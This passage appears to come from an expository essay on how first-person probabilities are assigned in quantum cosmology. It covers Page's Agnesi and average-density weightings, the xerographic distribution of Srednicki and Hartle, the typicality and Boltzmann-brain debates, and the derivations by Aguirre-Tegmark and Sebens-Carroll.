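Page finds this procedure natural, but he is choosing a rule when he averages over sizes. If we used N|a|² instead of |a|² at that step, we would get volume weighting. He acknowledges that the step is ambiguous and argues only that volume averaging is the simplest option.

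Another difficulty is time, because the toy universes exist only at a single moment. Under volume averaging, Boltzmann brains contribute the same tiny amount at each moment in the far future. If the future is infinite, these amounts add up to infinity and Boltzmann brains dominate after all. To keep the total finite, Page multiplies the contribution from each moment by 1/(1 + t²), where t is the age of the universe in Planck units (about 8 × 10⁶⁰ today). He calls this Agnesi weighting, after a curve named for the mathematician Maria Gaetana Agnesi.

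The scale-factor measure avoids Boltzmann brains only if new big bangs form faster than Boltzmann brains do in every type of vacuum that can support observers. Agnesi weighting doesn't need this assumption. Page adds that several rival measures would lead us to expect a negative cosmological constant, whereas the accelerating expansion of the universe suggests a positive one.

Agnesi weighting also favours earlier observers. Page compares the formation of the solar system with a time as far in our future as its formation is in our past. The factor 1/(1 + t²) is four times smaller at the later time, and space is 7.75 times larger, so an observation at the later time would count about 1/31 as much as one at the earlier time.

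This is testable in principle. The physicist Brandon Carter had used how late we appeared in Earth's habitable period to estimate how many very improbable steps the evolution of intelligent life required. If Earth stays habitable for about another billion years, Carter's method gives around 5 steps, and Page's weighting raises this to about 16. Nobody knows the true number, so for now these estimates are of little help in judging Page's weighting.

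Page admits that his function of time is ad hoc, and in *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures* (2014) he tries to do without it. For each time t, he divides the number of observations up to t by the volume of spacetime up to t. This average density should rise while stars warm inhabited planets, and later fall towards the very low density of Boltzmann brains. His "maximal average density" measure counts observations only up to the time when the average is highest. Since this gives no weight to anyone who lives later, he also proposes a "biased average density" measure, which uses a range of cutoff times and gives some weight to everyone.

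Both measures make Boltzmann brains negligible in Page's toy model, but this is unsurprising for a method based on finding the time when observers have been most common. Page concedes that the new procedures are in some ways more complicated than Agnesi weighting, and he is still looking for a simpler one.

### Awareness operators, humans and ants

There are far more ants than humans on Earth, so if ants have observations and every observation counts equally, it is surprising that we are human. Page suggests that human brains produce conscious perceptions much more efficiently than ant brains do, and that human observations should therefore have more weight. Greater complexity might be part of the reason, but he doubts that it is enough by itself.

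He includes such weights in a framework that he calls Sensible Quantum Mechanics. Each possible conscious perception has a positive "awareness operator", whose expectation value is its relative probability. If the quantum state describes a superposition of spacetimes S_k, this becomes

p_j = w_j Σ_k E_k ∫ W_k(x) n_jk(x) dV.

Here E_k is the weight of the spacetime, and n_jk(x) is the expected density at point x of brain states that produce the observation O_j. W_k(x) is a weight for the location, such as 1/[V(1 + t²)], where V is the volume of space at time t. The integral runs over the whole spacetime. The intrinsic weight of the observation is w_j, which would be larger for a human's perception than for an ant's.

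These weights conflict with the principles Page used in 2009. If O1 and O2 each occur once, the Probability Symmetry Principle makes them equally probable. But if O1 has three times the intrinsic weight of O2, its probability is 3/4. Agnesi weighting also makes O1 more probable if O1 occurs early in the universe and O2 occurs late. We could restate the principles in terms of weighted numbers, but we could not apply them without knowing the weights. The proof that projection operators fail still works, because it requires only that both observations have some positive probability whenever both occur.

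A bigger concern is that we can explain almost anything with the intrinsic weights if we choose them after seeing the evidence. To be a real explanation, the human-and-ant argument needs an independent theory of how much weight each kind of brain deserves. Page acknowledges that he has only a framework, and he compares existing detailed theories of consciousness to cargo cults.

### Why laboratory experiments do not settle the matter

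Suppose many copies of a laboratory each measure an electron whose probability of spin up is 0.64, and the results do not affect the size of the universe or the number of observers. The expected fraction of "up" results is then 0.64 in every component. The weighting of the components therefore makes no difference, and T3, T4 and T5 all agree with the Born rule.

Two tosses of a real coin give 0, 1 and 2 heads with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. T1 and T2 do not give these probabilities. T1 gives 1/3 to each result. For the two copies who each toss two coins, T2 gives about 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, which are 7/16, 3/4 and 7/16 divided by their sum. With a huge number of copies, every result almost certainly occurs somewhere, so T2 also gives 1/3 to each. Ordinary experiments are therefore evidence against T1, and against T2 if the universe is large.

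Page gives similar reasons why experiments would not reveal his later weights. All human observations take place in a tiny part of the universe, where a weight that varies only over cosmological distances is practically constant. The intrinsic weights of different observations by alert humans may also be nearly equal, though he speculates that striking coincidences have slightly more weight because they capture our attention.

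The remaining rules, T6 to T9, take the relative probabilities from T2 to T5 and raise them to some positive power. In the small example, squaring the values for volume weighting reduces the probability of O1 from 0.25 to 0.10. In *Possibilities for Probabilities*, Page calls the power s and asks how well experiments show that s = 1.

If someone is aware only of the total from a long series of measurements, the Born rule gives an approximately Gaussian curve for that total. Raising exp[−(x − μ)²/2σ²] to the power s gives exp[−s(x − μ)²/2σ²]. This leaves the mean μ unchanged but divides the variance σ² by s, and so divides the standard deviation σ by √s. With s = 4, for example, the curve is half as wide. Page mistakenly writes that the standard deviation is divided by s. His conclusion still holds, because the observed totals would cluster around the Born value for any s that is not too small.

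Someone who perceived many separate results at once could estimate s from how much those results fluctuate. Page puts the uncertainty at about 1/√n for n results in a single perception, so even 100 results would leave an uncertainty of about 10%. He assumes that s is exactly 1 because that is the simplest possibility.

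## Is the missing rule an assumption about which copy we are?

Page looks for the missing rule in physics, as a replacement for the Born rule. Srednicki and Hartle keep the Born rule for third-person probabilities and think the missing rule is an assumption about ourselves. To get first-person probabilities, we must also assign each copy a probability of being us. They call these probabilities the xerographic distribution (xerography is photocopying).

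Let D₀ be all the data that humanity has, and suppose the universe contains several copies of D₀ at different locations. Let ξ_A be the probability that we are the copy at location A, so that the ξ's sum to 1. If T is a theory of the quantum state and its dynamics, the probability that we will next observe q is

P(q | T, ξ, D₀) = Σ_A ξ_A P(q at A | T, D₀ at A).

The ordinary rules of quantum theory give every probability inside the sum, and the xerographic distribution gives the weights. For example, if the copy at A is certain to see up and the copy at B is certain to see down, the probability of seeing up is ξ_A, which is 1/2 only if we choose that value. The same free weight appeared as w in the POVMs that do not use Page's symmetry principle.

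A theory of the quantum state cannot supply these weights, because it does not specify which copy is "us". Hartle (2019) still held in *The Impact of Cosmology on Quantum Mechanics* that we need a further assumption if our data are not unique. Srednicki and Hartle add that Page also needs third-person probabilities, because his rules refer to locations, which exist only if spacetime behaves classically, and whether it does is a third-person question.

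### The red-blue model

Srednicki and Hartle illustrate their approach with a universe that goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles. On the "all red" theory every cycle is red, and on the "some red" theory only 10 are. An observer exists in each cycle with probability p_E, whatever its colour. We exist and observe that our cycle is red.

If we assume that we are typical of all observers, a theory with N_R red cycles out of N gives our data the likelihood

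(N_R/N) × [1 − (1 − p_E)^N].

The factor in brackets is the same for both theories, so seeing red favours "all red" by 10 to 1. If the theories started out equally probable, "all red" now has a probability of 10/11.

If we assume only that we are typical of the observers who see red, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − p_E)^(N_R). This is just the probability that at least one observer sees red. The ratio of the two likelihoods then depends on how common observers are:

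| Probability of an observer in each cycle | Ratio if we are typical of all observers | Ratio if we are typical of those who see red |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.6 |

When observers are common, somebody almost certainly sees red on either theory, so our observation hardly helps us choose between them. The two assumptions give nearly the same answer when observers are very rare, because we are then probably the only one and there is no question about which observer we are.

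We can also hold the theory fixed and compare the assumptions. Under the "some red" theory with p_E = 0.5, our data have a likelihood of 0.1 if we are typical of all observers and 0.999 if we are typical of those who see red. The data favour the second assumption by about 10 to 1, but Srednicki and Hartle acknowledge that this is trivial. A distribution that gives weight only to copies who see what we see will always do well on data we already have.

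*Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) applies their framework to a simple multiverse. For a fixed theory, the principle of mediocrity (the assumption that we are typical) gave our data the highest likelihood of all the assumptions compared. The paper proposes finding the combination of theory and assumption that the data best support, and inferring from it how typical we are. But the red-blue model suggests that new observations would be a better test than the data that led us to the assumption.

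### The dispute over typicality

The disagreement began when Hartle and Srednicki objected, in *Are We Typical?* (2007), to rejecting cosmological theories because they would make humans unusual. They imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us. They argue that it would be absurd to conclude that these "jovians" don't exist merely because humans would be in the minority if they did.

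If there are H humans and J jovians, the reasoning that Hartle and Srednicki criticise multiplies the theory's likelihood by H/(H + J). This would be correct if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the solar system and found a human. Nobody did, and Hartle and Srednicki call calculating as if somebody had the "selection fallacy". They point out that they are both human, and that squaring the factor for that reason would clearly be wrong.

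They concluded that we can infer from our data only that at least one copy of those data exists. If so, we cannot use the data to distinguish two theories that both make this certain, however many copies each predicts.

Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, agrees that no physical process selected us but thinks we may calculate as if one had. Suppose one region contains an observer with data D₁, and 999 regions contain observers with data D₂. Both kinds of data certainly exist, but he finds it reasonable to give D₁ a first-person probability of 0.001 and D₂ a probability of 0.999. He compares this to the many-worlds interpretation, in which we may calculate as if the wavefunction collapsed to one branch even though it never does. He suggests that if treating us as selected is a "selection fallacy", then treating the wavefunction as collapsed might be called the "Copenhagen fallacy".

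Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, argue that Hartle and Srednicki's method would make experiments pointless. If enough laboratories do an experiment, even a very improbable result almost certainly occurs somewhere, as in Page's example of the twenty coins, so we could never reject a theory without knowing how many other laboratories there are.

This objection seems decisive against using "at least one copy exists" as the likelihood. In 2008 Page accepted that Hartle and Srednicki had correctly worked out what standard quantum theory implies, and took the result as a reductio ad absurdum of that theory when there are copies. Srednicki and Hartle later agreed that third-person likelihoods are ineffective for comparing theories of a very large universe. In 2007 they had written that a complete quantum theory would in principle need no further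 assumption about typicality, but by 2009 they held that such a theory could not determine the xerographic distribution even in principle.

Page's argument does not show that we must be typical. His normalisation principle requires each theory's probabilities to sum to 1, but they sum to 1 for any xerographic distribution, even a very uneven one. He also defines an atypical observation as one with an unusually low likelihood, so it is almost true by definition that atypical observations are unlikely.

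The jovian example is still a problem for Page. He can reply that a theory with many jovians may have a high enough prior probability to make up for its low likelihood. But ants outnumber us, and he accounts for this by giving their perceptions less weight, not by doubting that they exist. We could do the same for jovians. Unless we know how much weight each kind of being deserves, we can infer little from being human about how many other beings there are.

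### Can we assume that we are not Boltzmann brains?

Srednicki and Hartle would treat typicality as a hypothesis, with its own prior probability, and test it together with the theory. They think we already do this in ordinary experiments. If many copies of a laboratory measure a constant of nature, a few will get badly misleading results by chance. We assume ours is not one of them and predict that the next measurement will agree with the earlier ones. If it does, that supports the assumption.

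Boltzmann brains are a harder case, because some of them would have exactly our data. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, consider a theory that predicts one ordinary observer with our data and many such brains. If we are equally likely to be any of them, our experience should become disordered almost at once. When this does not happen within a few seconds, we can reject the combination of the theory and the uniform distribution. If we instead set ξ = 0 for every Boltzmann brain, the same theory predicts an orderly future, and what we see supports it.

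They describe this choice as a "working assumption" that our memories and records are accurate, and say that all of science makes it implicitly.

One can object that this chooses the assumption because it is convenient. An assumption may be necessary for doing science without being true. The test also relies on our memory of what we predicted a few seconds ago, and a Boltzmann brain's memories would be unreliable.

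Even if we trust our memories, an orderly future shows only that the theory and the uniform distribution are not both right, so we still have to choose which to give up. Page would keep typicality and change the theory or the probability rule, whereas Srednicki and Hartle are willing to give up typicality. If we always exclude Boltzmann brains by assumption, a theory that predicts huge numbers of them makes the same predictions for us as one that predicts none, so our observations could never count against a theory for producing too many.

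### A coin that decides how many observers exist

So far we have used the xerographic distribution only to divide probability among the copies in one universe. Page's rules also differ in how they weight components with different numbers of observers. Suppose a quantum coin has equal amplitudes for heads and tails. Heads leads to a universe with 1 observer, and tails leads to a universe with 1,000. The observers are all identical until they look at the coin. How likely is an observer to see tails?

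Volume weighting uses the expected numbers of observers, which are 1/2 for heads and 500 for tails, so it gives tails a probability of 1000/1001. Observational averaging gives 1/2. Volume averaging also depends on how much space there is. If the tails universe has r times as many regions as the heads universe, the probability of tails is 1000/(1000 + r). This is 1000/1001 if the universes are the same size, 1/2 if r is 1,000, and 1/1001 if r is a million. Adding empty space changes the answer without changing any observer's circumstances.

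We can think of the rules as different ways of selecting an observer. Volume weighting selects from all the observers in both components, with each observer's chance proportional to the weight of their component. Observational averaging first selects a component that has observers, then one of the observers in it. Volume averaging selects a component, then a region in it, and starts again if the region has no observers.

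Srednicki and Hartle say that their assumption that we are typical of all observers appears to be equivalent to observational averaging. They multiply the ordinary quantum probability of each arrangement of observers by a uniform distribution over the observers in it. They therefore keep the Born weights of the components, but their likelihood also includes the probability that any observers exist, which Page's normalisation would divide out. Volume weighting and volume averaging change the relative weights of the components, so a distribution over the copies within each component cannot reproduce either rule. We could extend the distribution to all the copies in all the components, but our probability of being in a component would no longer be its Born probability.

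In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses two principles that give the same answers for the coin. The self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers in our reference class, the group we count ourselves among. Page quotes a stronger version about "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's experience. The self-indication assumption is that, other things being equal, our existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

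Suppose only one outcome of the coin toss is real. Self-sampling alone leaves the probability of tails at 1/2, as in observational averaging, because either outcome guarantees that someone in our situation exists. The self-indication assumption weights each outcome's probability by its number of observers, which gives tails a probability of 1000/1001, as in volume weighting.

The match with self-sampling depends on treating heads and tails as alternative worlds. If both branches are real, as in the many-worlds interpretation, we could put all 1,001 observers in one reference class and sample from them equally. Self-sampling would then give 1000/1001 as well.

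Volume weighting also matches the self-indication assumption only in part. Within a single theory, it favours components with more observers, but Page normalises the probabilities for each theory separately. A theory on which everyone sees red gives red a probability of 1 whether it predicts ten observers or ten billion, while the self-indication assumption would favour the theory with ten billion. Volume averaging matches neither principle, because both are about observers, not empty space.

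### Does an infinite space supply the rule?

Aguirre and Tegmark argue that in an infinite, statistically uniform space we don't need the Born rule as a separate postulate. Suppose N replicas of an experimenter each measure an electron whose Born probability of spin up is p. The combined state is a superposition of all possible sequences of results. Aguirre and Tegmark define a "confusion operator", which keeps only the sequences in which the fraction of spin-up results differs from p by more than some small amount ε. The squared size of this part of the state is at most 2exp(−2ε²N). For a million replicas and ε = 0.01, this is less than 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷, and it approaches zero as N grows. They conclude that in an infinite space, a fraction p of the observers see spin up in every part of the state we need to consider.

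This fraction is a third-person fact. To conclude that *we* will see up with probability p, we must also assume that we are equally likely to be any of the replicas. This assumption is called a uniform xerographic distribution. Aguirre and Tegmark say explicitly that their result holds "if one identifies probabilities with the relative frequencies" of outcomes in space. The assumption is natural because the replicas differ only in location, but making it means assuming the missing rule rather than deriving it. Aguirre and Tegmark also assume that we can ignore a part of the state whose size is zero.

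Their setting removes some of the disagreement about components. Suppose the coin toss happens independently in infinitely many places, and each toss produces 1 local observer if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Half the tosses come up tails in every component that matters, so 1,000 out of every 1,001 observers see tails. Since this proportion is the same in all those components, all three rules give 1000/1001. Observational averaging gives 1/2 only if the universe contains a single such coin, so its answer can depend on tosses too far away for us to observe.

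Aguirre and Tegmark set aside the measure problem and do not compare the numbers of observers in regions with different inflationary histories. Such comparisons are among the cases where cosmologists most need a rule.

### Can a principle about self-location supply it?

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, attempt a more ambitious derivation within the many-worlds interpretation. A measurement splits the state into branches in less than about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, but a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so for a moment there is a copy of the observer on each branch and none knows which branch she is on. Sebens and Carroll propose the Epistemic Separability Principle, which holds that the probabilities she assigns should not depend on the state of her environment.

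Suppose Alice measures an electron with equal amplitudes for up and down but has not yet looked at the result. One screen shows "up" or "down", and another shows a heart or a diamond. We can wire the second screen to show the heart when the first shows "up", or to show it when the first shows "down".

1. The combined state of Alice and the first screen is the same for both wirings, so the probability of down must be the same.
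2. The combined state of Alice and the second screen is also the same for both wirings, so the probability of a heart must be the same.
3. With the first wiring, the heart is on the up branch. With the second, it is on the down branch.

With the first wiring, the probabilities of up and down are therefore equal, because each equals the probability of down with the second wiring. Up and down must then each have probability 1/2. If the Born probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll use additional screens to divide the larger branch into two, which gives three branches of equal amplitude, each with probability 1/3.

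A stronger version of the principle adds that it does not matter where or when the copies exist, so identical copies on the same branch are equally probable. Together, the two results give each observer a weight equal to the squared amplitude of her branch. Her probability is that weight divided by the total for all observers in the same situation. For the quantum coin, this gives tails a probability of 1000/1001, as volume weighting does.

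Sebens and Carroll say that this resolves the ambiguity Page found. It gives a definite answer for identical observers, but the principle already excludes observational averaging. Observational averaging gives the heads observer a probability of 1/2 and each tails observer only 1/2000, because each tails observer shares her branch with 999 others. The principle treats those others as part of her environment, so they cannot affect her probability relative to the heads observer. Someone who thinks the right answer for the coin is 1/2 therefore has a reason to reject the principle. Sebens and Carroll consider the principle well motivated but not certain, and call their derivation provisional.

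They also have to assume that Alice splits as soon as the electron's state does, even before the result has affected her. They note that we could write the same quantum state as a single Alice with a branching environment. In *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, Kent (2014) considers the problems with their approach "likely sufficient to doom" this attempt to explain many-worlds probabilities.

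Page replies that Sebens and Carroll implicitly equate the probability of an observation with the probability of its branch. In his own framework, the relative probability of an observation also depends mostly on the observer's local state, but he multiplies it by weights for the kind of observation and its place in spacetime, which the local state does not determine. The strong version of the principle would rule out Agnesi weighting, for example, which makes earlier observations count for more. But it does so by assuming that time and place are irrelevant, which is part of what Page disputes.

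Sebens and Carroll's rule can also fail to give an answer when the number of observers grows without limit. If the number on a branch grows as exp(ωt) while the branch's amplitude shrinks as exp(−γt), the total weight is finite only if γ is greater than ω/2. Otherwise the rule gives infinity divided by infinity, as in the usual form of the measure problem.
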